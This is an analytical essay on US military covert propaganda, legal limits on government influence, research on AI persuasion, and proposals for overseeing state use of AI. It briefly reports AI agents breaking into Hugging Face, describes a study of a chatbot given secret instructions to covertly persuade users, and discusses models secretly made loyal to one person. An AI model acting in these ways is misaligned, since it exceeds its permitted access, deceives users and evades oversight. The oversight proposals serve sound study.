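In June 2024, a Reuters investigation revealed that the military had used some of the accounts to spread distrust of Chinese vaccines, masks and test kits from spring 2020 to mid-2021 (republished by Interaksyon as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic*, 2024). Reuters identified at least 300 accounts aimed at the Philippines, where the Chinese company Sinovac supplied the first available vaccine. In Central Asia and the Middle East, the campaign played on fears that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin. A senior officer told Reuters that the planners "weren't looking at this from a public health perspective".

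Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them. The Philippines had one of the lowest vaccination rates in the region, but a scandal over a dengue vaccine had already made many Filipinos wary.

At least six senior State Department officials objected to the campaign. Embassies had once been able to block such operations in peacetime, but a secret order signed by Defense Secretary Mark Esper in 2019 let commanders bypass them. Facebook's staff easily identified the campaign's accounts and warned the Pentagon in summer 2020. The military promised to stop its COVID propaganda but didn't, so Facebook went to the National Security Council after President Biden took office. The council ordered an end to anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021, but some continued through April.

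A senior defence official told Reuters that these complaints led to an internal review in late 2021. The Pentagon then withdrew parts of Esper's order, required commanders to work closely with American diplomats, and restricted messages aimed at whole populations. A person who knew the review's findings said it criticised military leaders for weak control of contractors and the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for hiding the accounts' origin badly. An internal reviewer may reasonably worry about both, but the poor concealment allowed outsiders to discover the campaign. In February 2024 General Dynamics IT won a $493 million contract to continue this kind of work.

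The Pentagon admitted more to the Philippine government than to Americans. The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) reports that, in a document neither government released, the Pentagon conceded "some missteps" and claimed to have "vastly improved oversight" since 2022. But a Pentagon spokesman said an initial review had found that the military was not responsible for the Philippine posts Reuters had cited, and declined to say whether contractors were. The Philippine Senate, rather than the US Congress, held a public hearing on the campaign.

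### Domestic audiences and reports to Congress

American law protects Americans from their own military's propaganda much better than it protects anyone else. Under the statute reproduced in FindLaw's *Prohibition on use of funds for publicity or propaganda purposes*, the Pentagon may not spend money on propaganda "within the United States" unless a law specifically authorises it. Since December 2022 the U.S. Code has also barred clandestine military operations "designed to influence" American politics, policies, opinions or media. The word "designed" leaves a gap, because a false story written for readers in Manila can reach a Filipino family in California without anyone intending it. A Pentagon official is supposed to manage that risk.

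A second check is the law on covert action, meaning operations to influence events abroad that hide the American role. The president must approve each one in writing and report it to the congressional intelligence committees. But the law exempts "traditional military activities", and in 2019 Congress declared that clandestine military information operations count as such, in a provision that appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor*. The army therefore doesn't need the president's signature to run a fake account, though the CIA may.

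Congress replaced the signature with reports to other committees. The 2019 law requires quarterly briefings to the defence committees on all clandestine information operations. An analysis in Lawfare compared this to the framework Congress had already created for military cyber operations, which permits them and keeps legislators informed. In 2022 Congress also required written notice within 48 hours after a new influence plan starts or an existing one changes in scope. The notice must describe the audience, methods, staff, cost and desired outcome, so it should reveal any important use of AI.

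Nobody outside the government knows whether the committees were told about the anti-vaccine posts, though the duty to brief them was already in force. The newer notice might not have helped much, because it covers plans rather than individual messages, and the vaccine campaign grew out of a broader effort to counter China's account of the pandemic. The department first decides whether such a shift counts as a change in scope. The notice also arrives after the operation has begun, and the law does not require a public version.

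### A GAO ruling on covert propaganda

The remaining check is public. Protect Democracy (2026) explains that since 1951 Congress has attached a ban on unauthorised domestic "publicity or propaganda" to spending laws. GAO issues legal opinions on whether agencies have broken the ban, and treats a message as covert propaganda if the agency hides from the audience that it is the source.

The best-known case involves the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 2014 the EPA was promoting a disputed proposed rule on which waters federal law protects. It wrote a message for Thunderclap, a service that posted the same text from many volunteers' social media accounts at once. About 980 people signed up, with a combined audience of around 1.8 million. The message was in the first person, as if each volunteer had decided to speak up for clean water.

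GAO (2015) found that an EPA message was covert propaganda because its final readers could not see that the agency had written it. The volunteers who shared the message knew its source, but their friends and followers did not. GAO found the agency's hashtag campaigns on the same subject lawful. It also found that two links in an EPA blog post amounted to illegal lobbying because they led to appeals to contact Congress.

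The ruling meant that the spending also violated the Antideficiency Act, which bars agencies from spending more than they have, because an agency has no money available for a purpose that Congress has forbidden. An agency must report a violation to the president and Congress, and officials can in theory lose their jobs or face prosecution. In FedScoop's *EPA social media post was 'covert propaganda'*, the EPA said it had followed the law. Nine months later its formal reply, EPA (2016), still referred to "alleged violations". GAO gave the public a clear account of what the agency had done but could not make the agency agree.

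The rest of the executive branch doesn't have to accept GAO's reading either. GAO held that ready-made television news stories break the ban if viewers cannot tell that the government produced them, and it repeated this position in *Video News Releases* (2005). Justice Department lawyers had already concluded that such stories about Medicare were lawful because they were informational.

GAO has applied its test to the Pentagon too. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the department gave briefings, travel and access to retired officers who appeared on television as independent analysts. According to a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2011), GAO found in 2009 that the department had clearly tried to sway public opinion, but had neither paid for favourable comments nor hidden its role, so the programme was lawful. GAO's *Department of Defense--Retired Military Officers as Media Analysts*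 (2009) did not address whether the officers had told viewers about their ties to defence contractors.

The fake accounts of 2022 would probably have failed GAO's test if their operators had aimed them at Americans, but the ban did not apply because the audience was abroad. The ban also doesn't cover falsehoods published openly, since the test concerns who is speaking, not whether the message is true.

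### Generative AI since 2025

There is little public evidence that the US military uses generative AI for covert influence. In August 2025 The Intercept, an investigative news site, published details of a document in which Special Operations Command sought AI agents that could influence foreign audiences and "suppress dissenting arguments". A command spokesman said such work did not target Americans and that humans would oversee the AI. The document lists technology the command hoped to buy and doesn't show that the command has used it.

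Open use within the United States is easier to document. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of a protester's arrest in Minnesota that had been altered, apparently with AI, to make the protester appear to be crying. Another official had already posted the original, in which the protester looked calm. The altered picture would not meet GAO's test for covert propaganda because the White House posted it from its own account.

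The clearest case from another democracy concerns Israel. In October 2025 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a network of more than 50 fake accounts on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. When Israel bombed Tehran's Evin prison that June, the network posted an apparently AI-generated video of the attack so quickly that the researchers suspected advance knowledge. They thought the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a closely supervised contractor, based on timing and content, but had no internal documents to confirm this.

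AI companies could know more, because they can see how customers use their models. OpenAI has named firms in allied countries. In May 2024 it reported that Stoic, an Israeli company, had used its models to write posts for fake accounts, and in June 2025 it named a Philippine marketing firm that had praised President Marcos. It attributed neither campaign to a government. *The New York Times* reported that an Israeli ministry had commissioned Stoic's campaign, but the ministry denied it.

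The threat reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2024 and 2025 do not appear to attribute any operation to the US government. There may have been nothing to find, but both companies won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million in summer 2025. They may not treat a government customer's authorised work as misuse, or may be unable to see it on a classified network. Meta's 2022 report shows that an American company can trace a campaign to its own country's military and publish the link.

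### How persuasive is AI?

The campaigns of 2022 mostly failed to attract an audience. AI might change that by letting a few operators hold thousands of private conversations at once. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive AI is in such conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, which supported the research.

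Researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to, much like someone chatting with a fake account. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

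The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded more, whether or not the claims were true, and participants could rarely tell when a partner was making things up. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

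These participants had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for the subject to come up. They built a general-purpose assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for eight weeks, after a month to get used to it. For one group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the topic fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and some had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

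| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The one-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the broader measure in the first row showed a small effect. The assistant had few openings to persuade users. Even after the researchers added features that steered users towards economic topics, 40% of the covert group never saw the subject mentioned. Users whose habits gave the assistant more openings were no more persuaded than the rest. The covert group also found the assistant more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

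This is reassuring about chatbots with hidden instructions, but less so about fake accounts. The assistant had to hide that it was trying to persuade anyone, while a soldier or an AI agent posing as a Filipino nurse hides only who is speaking. The soldier or agent can argue about vaccines as openly as the debaters did, but first has to get people to talk, which is the difficult part.

Suppose a campaign messages a million people and 2% of them agree to a full conversation. If each conversation worked as well as the open ones in the American experiment, the campaign would gain 21% of 20,000, or 4,200 supporters. If the effect then faded as it did in the British study, about 600 would remain some months later. A popular chatbot that raised support among a million users by one percentage point would gain 10,000, though the experiment's results are also consistent with no gain. The 2% is invented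 and the two studies covered different policies, but the example shows why the number of people reached can matter more than how persuasive each conversation is.

Outsiders also have a better chance of detecting the chatbot's hidden instructions. Velez and colleagues point out that such instructions must affect what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could ask it the same questions repeatedly and look for a political shift. They could not do this with private messages from a fake nurse in Manila, because only the recipient, the platform and the military or its contractor might be able to read them.

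## Proposals for overseeing the state's own AI

The public learned about the military's fake accounts because technology companies looked for them and chose to share what they found. Reformers want more dependable checks on how governments use AI, and have proposed an independent board, a file on every system, private auditors, a duty to report failures, and a testing centre with a legal basis. Several of these plans apply to AI companies, so they would need changes before they could work for an army or an intelligence agency.

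### A board for national security AI

In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to manage the risks of AI that affects people's rights or safety, and to let people challenge some of the decisions made with it, but it exempted national security systems. Under Just Security's plan, a new board or an enlarged version of the existing privacy board would oversee all the exempt systems, whatever an agency used them for.

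The board could read classified files and question staff. Congress would specify that the board's access included training data, test results and models. Each agency would also have to name a senior official to tell the board about every national security AI system the agency had or planned. Members would work full-time, and the board could set up a committee of outside technical experts.

The board could recommend that an agency stop using a system whose benefits did not clearly outweigh its risks to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, but it could not order the agency to stop. It would publish as much as secrecy law allowed. It would also have to ask agencies to declassify its reports and challenge agencies that kept too much secret, which the privacy board has not always done.

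Just Security published the plan while Joe Biden was president. President Trump's dismissals have since left the privacy board without a quorum, and a president could do the same to a new board modeled on it. Congress could reduce this risk by expressly protecting members from dismissal, if the courts allow it, and by letting the remaining members publish when seats are empty. It could also adopt the rule that requires the energy secretary to answer the nuclear safety board in public. None of this would help if a president nominated nobody, so the board would also need staff with their own right to investigate and publish.

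### A file on every system

Even a well-staffed board could examine only a few systems a year, but federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that agencies do much of the groundwork themselves. An agency that relied on AI to write regulations or decide people's cases would have to keep a "Model and System Dossier".

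The file would describe what the system does, where its data came from and whether a person reviews its outputs. It would give error rates, broken down by group where that matters, and record attempts to make the system fail. If the agency knew of a fault and used the system anyway, it would have to explain why. The file would also name the officials responsible, list anything the supplier refused to disclose and log every change.

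Suppose an agency uses a model to assess disability claims, and an update raises the share of refusals from 30% to 38% even though the law hasn't changed. Caputo would treat this as a "material model change", because the agency has in effect changed the rule it applies. The agency would have to update the file, announce the change and explain its expected effects. A minor update would need only an entry in the log.

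An audit unit inside the agency would first check the agency's file on an AI system. Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office would check it from outside, and a central reviewer, perhaps in the White House budget office, would concentrate on the most important systems. Auditors could also look at how officials use the software. An official who never overrules it, or who approves its suggestions faster than anyone could read them, is probably not checking them.

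The courts would give agencies a reason to take the audits seriously. If an agency had tested its system properly and obtained independent verification, judges would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. Otherwise they would be more sceptical. The file would be part of the official record, so someone refused a benefit could search it for flaws the auditors missed. A judge could then order a specific repair, send the decision back or cancel it.

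An obvious objection to the plan is that American government already has too much paperwork. Caputo agrees that it does, citing an air-quality rule that took three years to change one number and came with a 200-page explanation. The plan's defence is that an agency can reuse one audit across thousands of cases and automate much of the checking, so costs should grow more slowly than the systems' complexity. Caputo accepts that the proposal fails if they don't.

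The plan would be harder to apply to the military. A file on a targeting system would be mostly secret, and the people at risk from its mistakes can rarely sue in an American court, so the Defense Department would gain little from a judge's approval. Congress would have to apply the pressure, for example by withholding a system's funding until GAO certified that its file was complete. GAO would also be a better central reviewer than the budget office, which works for the president. Even a secret file would be useful after an accident, because its log would show which version of the model was running at the time.

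### Private auditors under public supervision

GAO and the inspectors general have few people who can test a model. Brundage and colleagues want to build up a profession of private auditors who can. These auditors would examine AI companies rather than governments, with access to a model's internals and training records and to the company's internal decisions and staff. They would also examine models that a company uses only internally.

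The proposal sorts audits into four levels. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more and take less on trust. At the fourth, they could rule out any serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do audits at the top two levels. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when those conditions changed, because an update can make an audit misleading within days.

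Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor. A non-profit body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, and the government would approve the body's standards. The American board that oversees accounting firms works in a similar way. The company's directors, and sometimes regulators, would get the full audit report, while the public might get only a summary or a redacted version.

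An auditor could not stop anything directly. But Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits when they buy AI, with especially strict rules in fields such as health and defence, so a company that did badly in an audit could lose a military contract.

Auditors paid by the companies they examine have a reason to be lenient, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay them. For the state's own AI, a larger problem is that the audit covers the supplier, while many faults arise from how an army sets up and uses the product. The department buying a system could also waive the audit if it was in a hurry. It would be better for GAO to hire the same auditors, pair them with security-cleared staff and send them into the department. They would already know the model, and the department would not be paying them.

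Congress has considered a form of private auditing that leaves out the state's own use of AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft of 2 June, would license private organisations to audit the developers of the most powerful models. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers certain ways in which a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. But it excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", which can include a mistaken air strike that kills far more than 50 people.

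### Putting CAISI into law

The same draft would establish CAISI in statute and give it $300 million over three years, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Campaigners and labour groups attacked it because it would override state AI laws. A narrower bill about the centre moved faster. The Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on 18 June 2026 with five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0.

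The 16 June text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would let the centre run secret and open tests of models under voluntary agreements with companies. The director could also assess "any relevant artificial intelligence system", which seems broad enough to include one that the Pentagon has bought. But the bill does not require departments to hand over their systems, and it gives the director no enforcement power.

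A clause headed "Optional Publication" would let the director choose whether to publish an assessment. Information supplied by a company would stay secret unless the company agreed to release it, and no government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The law would expire after five years.

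The bill's text is dated a week after news that CAISI's reviews had been halted. The bill would improve the centre's position a little, because a commerce secretary could no longer rewrite its purpose with a press release and the director would have an explicit legal power to publish. But the secretary could replace a director who used that power against the administration's wishes.

Congress could require the centre to test AI systems that the government uses and to publish the results after a fixed delay, with operational details removed. None of the amendments that the House Science Committee listed dealt with either requirement. Supporters of the voluntary approach can object that companies would stop cooperating if the centre published their secrets. That is a good reason to protect trade secrets and unrepaired faults, but it does not justify leaving publication optional when the government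 uses the system being tested.

Funding would also limit the centre. The bill authorises $20 million a year, but Congress appropriated only up to $10 million for 2026. Roll Call (2026) reported that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure. Obernolte proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment.

### Reporting incidents within 24 hours

At the same session the committee approved a bill for a voluntary national programme to collect reports of AI flaws and failures. Interest in AI accidents grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam called in August for adding language on AI containment to another bill, the FRONTIER Act.

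In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a compulsory system based on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakened one of the case's claims would count as an incident.

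Suppose the case claims that the model cannot help a programmer with no security training find and exploit flaws in a realistic network. If a user without that training does this with the model's help, the company must report it even if nobody is harmed. The definition therefore covers near misses, which are usually far more common than disasters and from which people can learn the same lessons.

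The table sets out Ortega's steps and the changes that each would need if the operator were an army or an intelligence agency.

| Step | Ortega's rule for a company | Change for an army or agency |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Argue that the model poses no unacceptable threat to national security | Argue that the system is safe enough for a named task, such as suggesting targets |
| Incident | Any event that weakens a claim in the case | Also count credible reports from outside, such as from journalists and aid groups |
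| Notice | Tell a government agency at once, and within 24 hours of discovery | Tell an overseer outside the department, and preserve all logs |
| Containment | The agency coordinates emergency measures | The overseer can suspend the system for that task |
| Investigation | The agency can test the model extensively, see some of its internals and read documents | The overseer also gets operational records and interviews with the people who used the system |
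| Repair | The agency can make all relevant companies improve their safeguards | The order binds every unit that uses the system |

The case has to change because a military hacking unit may buy a model for its ability to break into networks. For a targeting system, the case might claim that no target reaches a commander until someone has checked its record against images less than 90 days old. An analyst who found a ten-year-old record on the list could then report it as an incident before anyone fired. With that rule, the analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab might have reached someone who could act on it.

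The 24 hours start at discovery, so outside reports must count as discovery. Otherwise, a department could keep the period from starting by not looking for problems. Who receives the reports also matters. Ortega wants a government agency to keep itself informed about dangerous models, which makes sense when companies do the reporting, but an army that reported to its own ministry would not be informing anyone outside it. The public would also need some information, such as a quarterly count of incidents and suspensions.

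Commanders would object most to suspension, since losing a system in the middle of a battle could get people killed. The overseer could limit a suspension to one task, for which troops would return to their earlier procedure. The president could keep the power to overrule the overseer, but only in writing and with notice to Congress. Such a broad definition would probably produce many trivial reports at first, but the department could reduce the number by making only claims it could support.

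### Who sets the acceptable risk?

A department could satisfy every step of such a system by promising very little. If it claimed in its safety case only that a targeting system would be right most of the time, hardly any error would count as an incident. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this kind of weakening has already begun, with AI companies and safety organisations borrowing terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from engineering but dropping the agreed limits on risk that gave those terms force.

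Khlaaf and Myers West think defence priorities make this worse. Starr, the nuclear engineer whose work they draw on, observed that military organisations and autocracies judge risk mainly by what preserves the regime, whereas democracies also consider danger to each individual. Khlaaf and Myers West consider laxer limits self-defeating because enemies can exploit unreliable models in weapons and infrastructure. Military safety standards also influence civilian ones, so lax standards can spread.

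They also reject average human performance as the standard. Suppose that out of 1,000 targets, analysts misidentify 20 and a model misidentifies 10. AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so all 10 of the model's mistakes might be schools in former barracks, repeated in every unit that uses it. That is a good reason to examine the kind of error as well as the rate, but the comparison of rates is still important, because if the model really does replace the analysts, misidentifying ten fewer buildings matters a great deal.

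People who want security agencies in charge can answer that outsiders don't know what the enemy can do, and that delay also harms people, such as soldiers who die for lack of a working tool. They can also argue that security officials are not always lax, since the NSA has reportedly slowed the release of several models. Some advocates of tighter limits take part of this argument seriously. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a post from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, warns that "protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition" and prefers safeguards that do little to slow adoption.

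These are strong arguments for letting the agencies measure the risk, but much weaker ones for letting them set the limit. Congress could set a maximum error rate for each kind of use, in a secret annex if necessary, and require a signed waiver whenever a department exceeded it. Legislators would probably choose some limits badly, but a department that wanted a looser limit would have to ask for it instead of quietly adopting it.

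### Rules against an AI-assisted coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers the more extreme danger that a head of state or a few officials could use AI to seize power. It assumes systems much more capable than those of early 2025. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an unlawful order, as some South Korean commanders did in 2024, but software that replaced them might obey whoever controls it.

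The report proposes that government AI should follow the law and should not serve a party's interests. No single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, so orders might have to pass through several officials, possibly with a judge able to veto them. Armed forces should also use AI from several suppliers, in case one has secretly made its models loyal to someone. Independent auditors would search models for such loyalties. Legislators from all major parties would see the details of military uses, and the public would get redacted versions.

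A leader strong enough to attempt a coup might also be strong enough to scrap these rules. Forethought accepts that this is true of many of the rules, but replies that a government cannot change a supplier's contract terms on its own, that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control, and that many would-be plotters act only when they see an easy opportunity.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic weakens the point about contracts, since the department soon made a deal with OpenAI instead. Having several suppliers protects a country against one corrupted model, but it also lets a government turn to the least demanding company. Limits written into law would apply to every supplier.

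Forethought's later post proposes that Congress require agencies to log their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. The logs matter because government contracts often forbid suppliers to keep any data, which can leave the department with the only record. Software would automatically send suspicious entries to a body such as the surveillance court or a congressional committee. GAO would get more capacity to audit national security AI, and staff who saw abuses could report them to Congress. Congress could attach such rules to the annual defence and intelligence bills, which it has to pass anyway.

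### Logs that show tampering

A department that holds the only record can alter it. Engineers can make alterations detectable with a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. The widely used SHA-256 function turns the words "hello world" into a 64-character string beginning b94d27b9. With a capital H, the string begins 64ec88ca. In practice, nobody can work backwards from the string to the file or create a different file with the same string.

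In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes the record of who approved a target, that entry's hash will no longer match the one stored in the next entry. An official could recalculate the hashes in all later entries to hide this, so the department should send the latest hash to a court or a congressional committee every day. The recipients would learn nothing about the targets, but could later prove that someone had rewritten the log. They could not tell whether the log was accurate or complete to begin with.

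Forethought suggests taking a hash, or digital fingerprint, of a model immediately after training and keeping copies in several safe places. If evaluators recorded the hash of the version they tested, an inspector could check whether an army was running the same version. A match would not cover the instructions, filters and databases around the model, which would need their own hashes.

### A sealed report

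The same method lets an overseer commit to a secret report without revealing its contents. Suppose an overseer finishes a classified report on a targeting system on 1 March 2027. One of the report's 200 paragraphs warns that the software displays old records without their dates.

The overseer adds a long random code to each paragraph and hashes the paragraphs separately. Without the codes, an outsider could guess likely sentences, such as "The system met the standard", and test whether their hashes matched. The overseer then hashes the list of 200 hashes and publishes the result the same day, with a report number and a release date of 1 March 2030. A court and a congressional committee keep sealed copies of the text and the codes.

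In 2028 the system contributes to a strike on a hospital, and officials say that nobody could have foreseen the fault. On the release date, the government publishes 170 paragraphs with their codes, but only the hashes of the 30 that are still sensitive. Any reader can hash the 170, put the other 30 hashes in their places and hash the full list. If the result matches the string from 2027, the published paragraphs are exactly as the overseer sealed them and the warning came before the strike. The reader also knows that 30 paragraphs are missing and where they belong.

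A matching hash cannot show that the warning was correct, that the overseer saw everything it needed or that nobody pressured the authors before they sealed the text. An overseer could also seal one report that praises the system and another that condemns it, then release whichever suits it. A public register with one numbered entry for each inspection would make this much harder, because every entry would eventually need a matching text or an explanation. The hash function must also stay secure until the release date. Researchers broke an older one, SHA-1, in 2017, so a careful overseer would use two different functions.

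The seal doesn't guarantee that anyone will open the report either, so the release date needs legal force. Under President Obama's 2009 order on classification, officials must set a date for declassifying each secret, normally within ten years and at most 25. An army may have replaced an AI model several times by then. For an overseer's report on AI, a more useful limit would be three years, or one year after the department retires the system if that comes sooner. Someone outside the department should have to approve any extension.

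Even a statutory deadline may not ensure publication, since the surveillance court's March 2026 ruling stayed secret past its deadline. If the court and the committee holding the sealed copies had to publish the unclassified paragraphs on the due date, the department could no longer delay their release by doing nothing.
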